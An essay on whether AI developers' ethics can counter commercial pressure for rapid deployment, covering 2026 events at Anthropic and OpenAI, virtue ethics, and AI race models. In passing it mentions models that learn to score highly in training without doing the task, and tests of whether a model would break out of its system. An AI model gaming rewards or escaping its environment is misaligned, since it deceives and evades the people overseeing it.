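# Whether developers' ethical motives can counter commercial incentives for rapid AI deployment

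## Ethical motives, commercial pressure and how a release is decided

On 19 November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, listed its shares on the Nasdaq in the largest initial public offering on record. Eleven days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to tighten security and bring the model's behaviour closer to what people intend, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

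People who build AI systems often say they want to do good, but their companies usually earn more by releasing sooner. Whether good intentions can do much to counter that incentive is an old question in business ethics. The stakes are unusual in AI because the companies selling it describe it as possibly catastrophic. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*) that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

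### Motives and incentives

An ethical motive is a reason for acting based on concern for others or duty to them, rather than on personal gain. A researcher acts on such a motive when she reports a failed safety test even though the report will delay a launch that would raise the value of her shares.

Benevolence is wanting other people's good and acting to bring it about. For example, Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he began as a biologist looking for better treatments for diseases, some of which had affected his family, and moved into AI because he thought it would speed up that work. Respect means treating other people's rights, consent and claims as limits on what one may do, even for a good end. An engineer shows respect by refusing to train a diagnostic model on hospital records that the patients never agreed to share. Virtue is a settled disposition,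 acquired by practice, to notice, want and do what is right. A tester shows some virtue by rerunning a suspiciously clean result the night before a launch without being asked.

A commercial incentive is any financial or competitive reason to release a model earlier or more widely, such as revenue, investment, share price, staff equity or market position. A sales team, for example, has one when a large customer is waiting for the new model.

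Ethical motives can also favor rapid release. Someone who believes that a model will shorten the search for a cancer drug has an unselfish reason to release it quickly, and Amodei calls a halt to AI development undesirable, partly because of AI's benefits. Respect for patients depends less on the size of the benefit, because the patients have not consented, however large it is.

Commercial incentives can also favour caution. In *Ethics Is the Defining Issue for the Future of AI*, an article from the University of Virginia's business school, McCance argues that flawed launches damage trust and attract lawsuits and regulators, which costs more than the early gains are worth. The article gives no figures for that comparison, and the claim is more plausible for a biased lending tool than for a frontier model (one at or near the highest capability yet reached) with rivals close behind. Still,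 Anthropic told investors that its brand and results could suffer if it manages safety risks badly, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

A delay alone is weak evidence of a company's motive, because the same precaution can serve both safety and commercial interests. For example, securing a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, keeps a dangerous tool away from thieves and also protects the company's most valuable property. Better evidence comes from cases where a company delays, limits or refuses something and loses revenue or part of its lead as a result.

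### From pretraining to public release

A frontier model goes through roughly five steps before the public can use it. Job titles and sign-off rules differ between companies, but the people doing the work have much of the power to speed up or delay a release.

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which the model learns from very large amounts of data. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, Anthropic told investors that a training run can take weeks or months and cost many millions of dollars, with no guarantee of success. Top executives decide when a run starts, since they divide the company's computing power between research, training and paying customers. Engineers can bring the date forward by making the code more efficient, or delay it by saying that the data is not ready. A safety team can ask for stronger security before the run produces weights that could be stolen.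 The board has influence earlier, when it approves the big computing contracts, and investors have influence before that, because their money funds those contracts.

Next, developers train the raw model to follow instructions, use software tools and refuse certain requests. Much of this training uses rewards. The model attempts a task, a program or a person scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Executives set the target release date, but engineers choose much of what to score, and their superiors never look at most of those choices. An engineer who finds that the model has learned to get high scores without doing the task can, without asking anyone's permission, slow the release by spending an extra week on the problem or speed it up by ignoring it.

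In the next step, testing, staff and sometimes outside assessors try to find out whether the model will, for example, help with a cyberattack or break out of the system it runs in. The safety team has the most power at this step because it picks the tests and writes up the results, but it seldom controls the release schedule. Anthropic warned investors that its models could develop too fast for it to put adequate safety measures in place, as Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports. A company's published safety framework may specify in advance which results would block a release. Where it leaves room for judgement, an executive decides whether the test results justify delaying the launch.

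A developer's staff use a new model before customers do, often to build the next one, so the model can be worth its cost before anyone buys access to it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in 2025, and its researchers credited much of the speed-up to AI, according to KTVU. Executives and research leads decide who inside the company gets the model and for what. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic says it will try waiting 14 days before using any model that advances the frontier for research on making later models more capable. Customers and most investors never see this internal use and so cannot press for caution, which leaves that to people inside the company.

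Public release is the last step, and executives decide on it with the safety team's findings available to them. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic told investors it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and that it cannot promise to spot every capability it should restrict. Executives can also release a model to a few customers first or switch off some of its abilities. Staff objections can still affect the decision at this stage. According to KTVU, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, halted the rollout of its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September 2026 over safety concerns that its researchers had voiced. But an objection that would have delayed the work by a week during training now stops a launch, when the company has already paid for the computing and customers are waiting. This order of steps partly explains McCance's observation that companies that leave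 ethics until the end make it the weakest link.

Directors and shareholders influence releases less directly. A board rarely picks a release date, but it can replace the chief executive who does. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose members have no financial stake generally elects a majority of the company's directors, and a company controlled by the seven founders holds 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters. Public shareholders therefore cannot outvote the founders on these matters. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. Investors who want a faster release have to apply pressure through funding instead. For example, Google has promised Anthropic a further $20 billion if it meets performance targets, according to Hindustan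 Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*.

### Where the money comes in

Some of the public figures for the two companies are much more reliable than others. Anthropic's come from the prospectus it filed with the US market regulator. The rules require annual accounts in a prospectus to be audited, but not quarterly ones. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* gives the annual revenue, Nolan (2026) gives the latest quarter's figures in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic soars 34% to US$2 trillion valuation on Wall Street debut* gives the proceeds of the listing.

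OpenAI is still private. The journalist Ed Zitron made its audited 2025 accounts public, and the Financial Times verified them, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* in the newsletter capefearadvisors. Information about its 2026 finances comes mostly from unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg (*OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, The Straits Times), The Information (*OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount*, PYMNTS, 2026) and the Wall Street Journal (*OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, Hindustan Times).

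| Figure | Amount | Standing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic revenue, 2025 | $4.59bn | Filed annual figure (audit required) | Mint |
| Anthropic revenue, July–September 2026 | $17bn | Company-stated | Nolan |
| Anthropic operating loss, same quarter | $567m | Company-stated | Nolan |
| Anthropic spending commitments, 30 September 2026 | $895.4bn | Company-stated | Nolan |
| Anthropic share offering, November 2026 | $81.3bn, of which $79.4bn to the company | Company-stated | The Straits Times |
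| OpenAI revenue, 2025 | $13.07bn | Audited, but leaked | capefearadvisors |
| OpenAI operating loss, 2025 | $20.92bn | Audited, but leaked | capefearadvisors |
| OpenAI revenue, July–September 2026 | $10bn | One unnamed source | The Straits Times |
| OpenAI operating loss, same quarter | $10.9bn | One unnamed source | PYMNTS |
| OpenAI annualized revenue, end of November 2026 | $50bn | Unnamed sources | Hindustan Times |
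| OpenAI balance sheet, end of September 2026 | Over $130bn | Company-stated | Hindustan Times |

Annualized revenue is a projection of recent sales over a full year, not money already received, and the two companies have historically calculated revenue differently. Anthropic's net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026 is also mostly an accounting change. According to Hindustan Times, about $72.4 billion of it reflects a change in the value of convertible notes (loans that investors can swap for shares) and similar instruments, mainly because the company became more valuable.

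Computing is the largest cost and probably the one that puts the most pressure on release dates. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, and it must make many of its future payments whether or not it uses the capacity. Many customers pay by use, so a late release delays income while the bills remain due. According to Hindustan Times, Amodei said in a podcast early in 2026 that misjudging growth by a single year could bankrupt the company.

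If unnamed sources are right, OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter exceeded its revenue, so it relies on fundraising. It is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and has postponed its stock market listing until 2027. The Wall Street Journal's sources say sales were flat in October and November largely because GPT-6.2 had a weak debut, and investors say they have grown more worried about the company's finances. Because one weak model can worry investors so quickly, executives have good reason to want the next one released soon.

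Anthropic's growth has slowed too. Nolan reports that its revenue rose about 47% from the second quarter to the third, after rising 144% the quarter before, and that price cuts and discounts reduced the increase by roughly $600 million. Anthropic also told investors that its success depends largely on continuing to develop the most capable models, according to Financial Express.

Staff equity extends commercial pressure to individual employees. At the offer price, the stakes of Anthropic's seven founders were together worth nearly $150 billion, by a Reuters calculation in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026), and the listing was set to make thousands of people millionaires on paper. OpenAI bought back $7 billion of shares from current and former staff, according to unnamed sources in a report on a Chinese financial site, 金融界's *传OpenAI年化营收突破400亿美元！潜在IPO前夕再获强劲增长动能*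 (2026). An engineer who finds a fault in August may own shares whose price depends on a September launch. Employees may also want a high share price for benevolent reasons. Anthropic matches its employees' donations to charity and booked $2 billion in charges for this in the third quarter. Someone who has promised her shares to charity may find the pressure to launch harder to resist than plain greed, because giving in to it feels generous.

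A stock market listing adds commercial pressure by giving a company a public share price that changes by the minute. Anthropic sold its shares at $83; they opened at $111.50 and closed the first day at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Amodei took the opposite view that day, saying that a stronger financial position "only strengthens our resolve to do the right thing", as The Straits Times reports. He is partly right, because Anthropic had $146.6 billion in liquidity at the end of September, before the listing, and a company with that much money can survive releasing a model late.

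A company that delays a release may fall behind its competitors. Lotz reports that Amodei writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company is three months ahead, a six-week delay uses up nearly half of its lead.

### One developer, one company, the industry

Whether ethical motives can counter commercial incentives may depend on whether we look at what one developer, one company or the whole industry does.

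For a single developer, an ethical motive succeeds if it changes what that person does. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned publicly in September 2026 over the dangers of AI, The Irish Times reported in an article from the New York Times. His resignation did not by itself change any training schedule, because executives set those.

Ethical motives counter commercial incentives when a company delays, limits or refuses something that would have been profitable. This requires either agreement among people who can commit the company or one person with enough authority. A firm with conscientious engineers may still release on the original date if nobody above them moves it. A cautious chief executive can also slow down staff who want to move faster.

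Commercial pressure is hardest to counter across the industry as a whole, because if one company waits and its rivals carry on, an equally powerful model may reach the public at about the same time from another company. Anthropic warned investors that others may not adopt similar safety measures, leaving risks that its own measures may not fully mitigate. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow frontier development alone. Two people who attended an OpenAI staff meeting told the New York Times that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had said the company was willing to slow down alongside rival labs. The Irish Times reported that both companies feared an agreement to slow down might breach antitrust law, and that competitive Chinese models gave them another reason to hesitate.

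Amodei thinks a responsible company can improve the whole industry, because it wins recruits and customers and its rivals then copy it. That is possible, but it needs separate evidence, because a company's ethics and the industry's pace can change independently. An ethical company could hold back for a year while its rivals kept advancing, and a law that binds every developer could slow the whole industry without making anyone more ethical.

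## The case for cultivating character in AI developers

Virtue ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that starts from a person's character rather than from rules or consequences. Several philosophers of technology want to apply it to AI work, where engineers and testers make many decisions that their superiors never check. Their argument is mainly about the individual developer. It applies to a company only if the people who set release dates also have good character, and it barely covers the industry as a whole.

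The argument begins with the weakness of written principles. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) reports that at least 84 public and private initiatives had published principles for AI. Many commit developers to values such as fairness or human dignity, which reasonable people understand in different ways. A bank that promises fair lending could approve the same share of applicants from every group or hold every applicant to the same score. If average scores differ between groups, it usually cannot do both, so a developer has to choose. Mittelstadt also cites a study which found that the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional body, had little effect on the daily decisions of software engineers and students.

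Law, the obvious alternative to relying on developers' character, often comes after the harm. The Nuremberg Code on medical experiments dates from 1947, after the atrocities of Nazi doctors. The US Congress passed the National Research Act in 1974 in response to abuses such as the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left Black men's syphilis untreated. Lawmakers who tried to regulate a new technology sooner might not know what rules to write. Gorichanaz (2022), in *Designing a Future Worth Wanting*, asks readers to imagine deciding in 2005 whether it would be good for everyone to be on Facebook.

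The argument also depends on developers seeing many problems before anyone else does, which is only partly true. A tester may well be the first to learn that a model will help with a cyberattack. But Mittelstadt points out that no single person may fully understand a system built by a large team, and that developers may never find out how their choices affected other people. He adds that professionals behave worse when their potential victims are far away. The claim is therefore strongest for faults that show up in training and testing, which are also the faults most likely to affect a release date.

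If the rules leave gaps and a developer is the first to encounter a problem, a lot depends on whether she notices it and what she is willing to do about it. One tester may not notice that a result is suspiciously clean, while another may notice but keep quiet because the launch is close. A rule against hiding bad results would help with the second tester at most, but virtue would help with both because it includes noticing problems as well as acting on them.

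### Six virtues for people who build AI

The ethicist Thilo Hagendorff (2020) developed a detailed version of this idea in *AI virtues*. He started from three surveys of AI ethics guidelines, one of them his own, which rank principles by how often they appear. Fairness, transparency and accountability rank near the top, and sustainability and social cohesion near the bottom. For each principle, he asked which trait, once internalized, would incline a developer to build things that satisfy it. A just person, for example, would want a lending model not to discriminate even if no guideline required it. He grouped the principles by these traits and arrived at four basic virtues.

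| Virtue | What it inclines a developer to do | Some of the principles it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Justice | Avoid prejudice and favouritism, and use AI only where its use is fair | Fairness, non-discrimination, inclusion, diversity |
| Honesty | Admit mistakes, and disclose where training data came from and how the team checked it | Transparency, explainability, openness |
| Responsibility | Feel answerable for a system's effects even when many people built it | Accountability, liability, accuracy, attention to long-term consequences |
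| Care | Notice other people's needs and want to meet them | Safety, privacy, well-being, the common good, freedom, consent |

This method makes the list less arbitrary, but it carries over the vagueness of the guidelines. If people disagree about what fairness requires, two just developers may disagree too. Care is the bigger problem for release decisions. Hagendorff puts both well-being and consent under care, although the first is a matter of benevolence and the second of respect. When a release would do people a lot of good but also expose them to a risk they never accepted, a caring developer has reasons on both sides and no guidance on which should take priority.

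Someone could have all four virtues and still act badly, because mental habits and outside pressures can keep people from acting on their values. Psychologists call this bounded ethicality, and Hagendorff adds two second-order virtues to counter it.

The first is prudence, by which he mostly means self-knowledge. A prudent developer knows that people tend to rely on quick intuition when a question needs slow thought. She also knows that she may hold prejudices she would deny, and that harm to strangers, such as low-paid data workers in South-East Asia, can seem less serious to her than the same harm to colleagues. Most people think they are more ethical than average and blame others when something goes wrong. Many also have what psychologists call a value-action gap, such as saying that safety matters a great deal and then accepting rushed testing. The most relevant obstacle for a launch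 may be moral disengagement, in which people find ways to excuse themselves from their own standards. They might cite a noble goal, call a failed test a "known limitation", point to someone who behaves worse, or avoid reading the report.

The other second-order virtue is fortitude, the will to stick to one's ideals under pressure from circumstances, colleagues or a boss. Hagendorff includes deadlines and tiredness among these pressures, but he singles out money because it leads people to treat a moral question as a business decision. In one of his examples, managers want a risky product released as fast as possible, and an employee insists on piloting it first.

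Naming a virtue for each obstacle does not show that anyone can acquire it. If situations affect behaviour as strongly as Hagendorff thinks, developers may be least likely to show fortitude when the most money is at stake. Experiments on behaviour under pressure and interviews with developers could help answer this question.

### Judgement without a rulebook

In *Technology and the Virtues*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor gives a broader reason for wanting better people as well as better technologies. She thinks the effects of new technologies are very hard to foresee, especially when several combine, a condition she calls "acute technosocial opacity", according to a review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*. This makes it hard to rely on fixed rules, because their writers did not foresee the case, or to weigh consequences, because people cannot predict them. That leaves practical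 wisdom, which Vallor described in a Carnegie Council podcast as the ability to act well without a map or a rulebook for the situation.

Wise developers can't foresee the future either, so the case for wisdom has to be that it helps them cope with uncertainty. They release a model to a few people first, watch what happens and change their minds. Santa Clara University's *Virtue Ethics on the Cusp of Virtual Reality* quotes Vallor comparing the virtues to a blind man's cane. The comparison is apt when a company can take small steps, but less reassuring when a step is irreversible, such as publishing a model's weights. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews also finds Vallor's emphasis on what is new excessive at times, since tools have always shaped human life.

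Her own list of twelve virtues includes humility and self-control, which are missing from Hagendorff's list and seem useful in anyone who decides on launches. She also insists on good aims. In the Carnegie Council interview, she warned that a vicious person can be very good at weighing trade-offs under uncertainty, so a company that hires skilled risk analysts may still not have hired people who care who gets hurt.

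### What doctors have and AI developers lack

Medicine is the usual example of a profession that keeps to an ethic despite commercial pressure. Mittelstadt thinks the comparison mostly shows what AI lacks. Doctors broadly share one aim, the patient's health, and have a fiduciary duty to act in their patients' interests. An AI developer deals with customers, users and strangers whose interests conflict, with no group taking priority. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) claims more bluntly that market demand dictates the industry's goals.

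Medicine also has a long record of argument about what a good doctor is, and it has routines for putting principles into practice. Ethics committees settle hard cases, for instance, and hospitals write the results into policy. A doctor who breaks the profession's standards can lose her licence, and an injured patient can sue. A software engineer expelled from a professional body can keep working, because few countries require a licence to write software.

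Part of this contrast is out of date. Mittelstadt wrote in 2019 that companies owe their main duty to shareholders, but Anthropic's directors must now also weigh a public purpose. However, that duty falls on the board. Unlike a doctor, the engineer who trains the model has no patients and no licence that could be revoked.

Medicine is an awkward model for anyone who wants to cultivate character in developers, because it suggests that good conduct depends on more than character. People seem to find it easier to be good when their profession defines good conduct, teaches it and protects those who show it. Mittelstadt calls it "unacceptable" that people must rely on developers' personal convictions to protect their privacy and autonomy, and he notes that employees who put the public first often suffer serious personal consequences. He suggests licensing the developers of high-risk systems, perhaps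 starting with facial recognition for the police, and he wants ethical standards for businesses as well as for the people in them.

### How people might acquire character

Aristotle thought people become virtuous through practice, and few defenders of virtue think lectures can produce it. Hagendorff cites research in which ethics professors behaved no better than people outside the field. Vallor builds on Aristotle's view with seven practices, which Gorichanaz summarises. The main one is moral habituation, or learning by doing. For example, a tester who reports small awkward findings every week will probably find it easier to report a large one in launch week. The others are understanding one's relationships and roles, examining oneself, choosing one's own goals, paying attention to morally relevant facts, judging well between options, and extending concern to more people.

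Hagendorff suggests that companies teach staff about the virtues and about practical remedies for unfair or fragile systems, and convince them that their own actions make a difference. Staff could also make public commitments, since people feel bound by what they have said openly, and meet to discuss hypothetical dilemmas. Managers matter a great deal as role models because employees copy them. He also recommends hiring more women because, in the studies he cites, women are less tolerant of unethical conduct, though this would change who works at the company rather than anyone's character.

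He warns against some common methods, such as company fines for misconduct, which people may treat as a price and pay. Staff may also resist an ethics programme simply because management forced it on them.

His most promising measure is to reduce stress and time pressure so that people have time to think. It is also the hardest to achieve, because a company would have to slow down before it could develop the character that might persuade it to slow down.

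Guided discussion is cheaper, and researchers have tried it with people who work with AI. *The Socratic Dialogue as a Method for Virtue Ethics in AI* (Wilders, Martínez de Rituerto de Troya and Dobbe, 2025) describes a session at a Dutch bank with seven volunteers from its staff: four data scientists, two legal specialists and an expert in compliance and ethics. All had worked on or with AI in the department that monitors transactions for fraud and terrorism. Led by an outside facilitator, they spent about two and a half hours discussing how far they wanted a machine to track down crime.

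Each participant offered a real experience, and the group voted for one to examine. A legal specialist had once taken a call from a customer whose account the bank had frozen. The customer had an Arabic surname and had donated to an Islamic foundation, and her explanation sounded plausible. The procedure required the specialist to tell her that the freeze was terrorism-related and to transfer the call, and a manager gave the same instruction. The specialist later learned that the customer had done nothing wrong.

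The others questioned their colleague about the facts and feelings of the case, and the facilitator cut short anyone who started to judge. Then they imagined themselves on the phone. One data scientist expected to support the investigation and not feel so bad about it, while another expected to lose confidence in the system and want to protect the customer from it. The discussion also produced conflicting rules, including that a human mistake is more acceptable than a machine's and that machines judge more consistently than people. The group did agree on a duty to protect human dignity.

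Wilders and colleagues conclude that the dialogue cultivated practical wisdom and strengthened fortitude, but their evidence is thin. The participants did not name the virtues themselves; the researchers identified them afterwards from a note-taker's minutes (they made no recording, so that people would speak freely). They report no measurement before the session, no comparison group and nothing about how anyone later behaved at work. No launch depended on the outcome of the discussion. The study shows that seven people could reason carefully about a hard case together, but leaves open whether any of them became braver. The researchers also note that such dialogue takes time and a skilled facilitator, that having one's views questioned is uncomfortable, and that junior staff can be reluctant to speak up in front of their bosses.

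The story of the frozen account may be more instructive than the session. The employee noticed the problem, felt that something was wrong and raised it with a manager, but the procedure went ahead.

### One release decision, different motives

Good character does not settle what to do when helping people conflicts with respecting them. In medicine, good intentions did not remove the need to ask patients what they wanted. The American Medical Association's first code, from 1847, stressed a paternalistic duty to do patients as much good and as little harm as possible. Mittelstadt writes that over time the profession gave more weight to patients' autonomy, often after a scandal.

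Suppose a company has built a model that helps chemists find new drugs. Late in testing, the safety team sees signs that the model could also help someone make a poison for a mass attack, and asks for eight more weeks to build a safeguard. Suppose also that the model would save 1,000 lives a week through faster treatment, and the safeguard would cut the chance of an attack that kills a million people from 1% to 0.5%. These numbers are invented, and real ones would be far less certain.

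A benevolent executive compares the lives lost by waiting with the lives the safeguard would save. Waiting would lose 8 × 1,000 = 8,000 lives, and the safeguard would save 0.005 × 1,000,000 = 5,000 on average, so she releases the model now. If the safeguard cut the chance of an attack from 2% to 1% instead, it would save 10,000 lives on average and she would wait. Benevolence therefore delays release only when the estimates favor waiting, and nobody can estimate the chance of such an attack to within half a percentage point. She may also own shares that give her a reason to prefer one estimate over the other. If she were prudent in Hagendorff's sense, she would at least ask someone without shares to make the estimate.

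An executive who acts from respect first considers the people who would bear the risk. Most of them will never use the model, and none has agreed to the risk. Saving 8,000 other people does not entitle her to accept it on their behalf, so she holds back the general release. In the meantime, she might give the model to a few hospital laboratories that she has vetted and can supervise, which could preserve much of the medical benefit at much less risk to outsiders.

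Respect is also hard to practice, because an executive cannot ask everyone on Earth for consent. If every risk to a stranger needed that stranger's consent, nobody could drive a car. A workable standard has to require less, such as open disclosure and a level of risk that an accountable public body has accepted. An executive cannot create that body through good character alone.

Virtue affects how honestly a company reaches its verdict, but it does not add a further verdict. It influences whether a tester reports warning signs she is unsure about and whether an executive asks where the numbers came from.

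The executive who releases at once need not be greedy. Wendell Wallach, who interviewed Vallor for the Carnegie Council, noted that technology leaders appeal to cures for cancer and solutions to climate change, and he granted that the world needs innovation for both. The ethical case for speed also counts the people harmed by waiting. A patient who dies in the fifth week of the delay matters as much as someone killed in an attack, though no reporter will ever identify her, and she did not consent to the delay. On this view, caution can be a way of preferring deaths that nobody will blame on the company. Another week of testing might always catch something, so a company that counts only the harms of release will never release. Some faults also appear only once many people use a product.

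That charge is sometimes right. For example, a long delay would be hard to defend on grounds of benevolence or respect if a model read medical scans for clinics with no specialist, a doctor there could catch most of its errors, and patients knew that a machine was involved.

The case is much weaker when the harm would be permanent and fall on outsiders. After an eight-week delay the drug still reaches every later patient, but nobody can reverse a mass poisoning. The argument also assumes that releasing a model earlier brings treatment forward. New drugs go through years of trials, so releasing the model eight weeks earlier may not get a drug to patients eight weeks earlier, and much of what people do with a general-purpose model is unrelated to medicine. One way to check the motive is to look at who gets the model first. A company hurrying for the sake of patients should be willing to serve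 disease researchers cheaply while its best-paying customers wait.

### Necessary or sufficient

None of these writers claims that good character is enough. Hagendorff calls the virtues a precondition for ethical decisions, but he wants companies to work on their structures as well. Vallor describes her book as a strategy, not a solution, in a passage that Santa Clara University quotes. She told the Carnegie Council that an ethics of individual character is inadequate for problems that require collective decisions. She also said that people in Silicon Valley who want to take the long view struggle to find investment.

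Virtue isn't always necessary for safe conduct. An indifferent engineer will report a failed test if software logs every result and a second team reads the log. But somebody has to decide which tests to run and what counts as failing, and no procedure can cover a danger that nobody has thought of yet. A company whose staff don't care about safety may therefore pass all its own checks and still miss dangers that the checks left out.

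## The case that competition defeats good intentions

Even if an AI company's staff care deeply about safety, its rivals may have more influence on how quickly AI is deployed. People often conflate three arguments for this view. First, a careful company may lose ground to a less careful one. Second, competition may filter out the people and companies that put caution first over the years. Third, a developer who refuses to do a piece of work may change little, because somebody else will do it. Any of these can hold without the others. For example, an AI company might fall behind because of its scruples even though nobody could replace its engineers.

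### How a careful company loses ground

The argument about companies applies even to owners with good intentions. Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, imagines a business owner who values ethical conduct but will pay for less of it when her income falls. A competitor cuts its costs by hiring children and lowers its prices. The owner has to match those prices, so she earns less and becomes less willing to pay for adult workers. If margins are thin enough, she must hire children too or close. People then blame greed for the child labor, although competition spread it.

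Shleifer tells similar stories about bribery, executive pay, misleading company accounts and universities' commercial ventures. The accounting example is the closest match to AI because it involves companies competing for investors' money. During the technology bubble, many young companies paid for their operations by issuing shares. Flattering earnings let them raise that money more cheaply, and Shleifer thinks some might not have survived without creative accounting. If a frontier AI company delays a launch, investors may likewise prefer a faster rival. That matters most to a company that spends more than it earns, as OpenAI reportedly does.

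The argument assumes that caution is expensive or slow, that customers or investors reward companies that skip it, and that the careful company can't absorb the loss. The last assumption is often false. Shleifer accepts that moral pressure can work on companies with rents, meaning profits beyond what they need to stay in business. Protests can stop Nike from hiring children because its brand earns it such profits. Anthropic's large reserves also let it put ethics ahead of profit in some cases, but since it still runs at a loss, much of that money presumably came from investors and lenders who expect growth.

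Shleifer also thinks that competition improves ethics in the long run because it makes societies richer. Richer people are more willing to pay for ethical conduct, as customers and through law enforcement, and their moral views tend to become less tribal. This is a reasonable account of how child labour declined, but such slow change offers little help with an AI launch due next month. The argument also assumes that a society survives the mistakes it makes while getting rich, which is safe to assume of misleading financial accounts but disputed for frontier AI.

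Dewatripont and Tirole (2023) argue in *The Morality of Markets* that fiercer competition may not erode ethics. When competition intensifies, a company that acts on its scruples loses more customers, but it loses less profit on each one because prices and margins also fall. Under certain conditions the two effects cancel exactly, and a company's conduct then depends on its values and those of its customers, staff and investors.

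Two conditions are that prices can move freely and that the cost of behaving better rises in proportion to output, as it does for a farmer who gives each hen more room. The second condition fits AI badly, because a company pays to test a model once, however many people use it. There is also an exception for an unusually ethical company, which has to copy its rivals' conduct if it can't break even at the prices they charge. Dewatripont and Tirole cite evidence that non-profit hospitals gave more weight to financial results in managers' pay when they faced more competition from for-profit ones.

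### A race between two teams

AI companies face pressure beyond price wars, because being first may matter more than being cheap. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of a race to develop the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

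A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by a gap d. If the leader's safety is s, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety below s − d. Winning that way is worth almost s − d to the follower. Staying behind is worth (1 − e)s, because the leader succeeds with probability s and the follower values that success at 1 − e. The follower therefore overtakes if

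s − d > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > d/e.

To keep its lead, the leader must hold its safety at or below d/e. Since safety can't exceed 1, the leader chooses d/e or 1, whichever is smaller, which is also the result that Armstrong and colleagues give. With a gap of 0.2, the outcomes are:

| Enmity (e) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster | Value to the follower of staying behind | Value to the follower of overtaking |
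|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns match because the leader gives up only as much safety as it must to make overtaking pointless. If the leader started at complete safety when e is 0.5, the follower could overtake with a safety of just under 0.8 and gain more than the 0.5 it gets by staying behind. The leader would then reduce its precautions to get back in front, the follower would reduce its own again, and they would continue until the leader reached a safety of 0.4.

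Armstrong and colleagues give both teams the same enmity, but only the follower's enters the inequality, so the leader's goodwill doesn't affect the calculation. A leader that would be happy to see its rival succeed still has to cut its safety to 0.4 if the follower's enmity is 0.5. The follower may have unselfish reasons for its enmity, such as a belief that the leader would misuse a powerful AI. Two well-meaning companies that distrust each other can therefore end up in a dangerous race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also linked unsafe choices in a laboratory game to the fear of falling behind, and not only to appetite for risk.

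Goodwill could still help a leader that can irrevocably commit to a safety level. If the leader fixes its safety at 1, the follower wins with a safety of just under 0.8. The chance of disaster is then about 20%, compared with 60% when both teams keep adjusting and e is 0.5. A leader that cares more about avoiding disaster than about winning should prefer to lose this way. The commitment works best against a single rival, because several rivals would still race one another.

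A large lead also solves the problem, because if the lead d is at least as large as e, the leader can be completely safe and still win. Amodei says, though, that real leads are usually only a few months. Companies have an incentive to rush now so that they can use their lead for safety later, but their rivals can see them rushing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so it may not even serve the racer's own interests.

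The model is better at showing how distrust works than at predicting what any company will do. Nobody has measured e or d for real companies. The model also assumes a single race whose winner keeps the prize for good, whereas AI companies have so far competed over one release after another, and a company that loses one round can catch up in the next. Some safety work also makes an AI system more useful, so it may not slow a company down at all.

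### More rivals and more information

To study larger races, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random from between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means that skill matters much more than skipping precautions. When μ is 2 and enmity is 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
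| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger. When nobody knows any team's capability, a team in a crowded race has little chance of winning, so it has less to lose by cutting safety. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader of a larger field tends to have a closer rival, and so more reason to cut safety. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, because then only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

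Surprisingly, Armstrong and colleagues find that teams are safest when they know nobody's capability, including their own, because a team that learns it is nearly level with a rival has a strong reason to skimp on safety. Knowing every team's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own if enmity and μ are both low.

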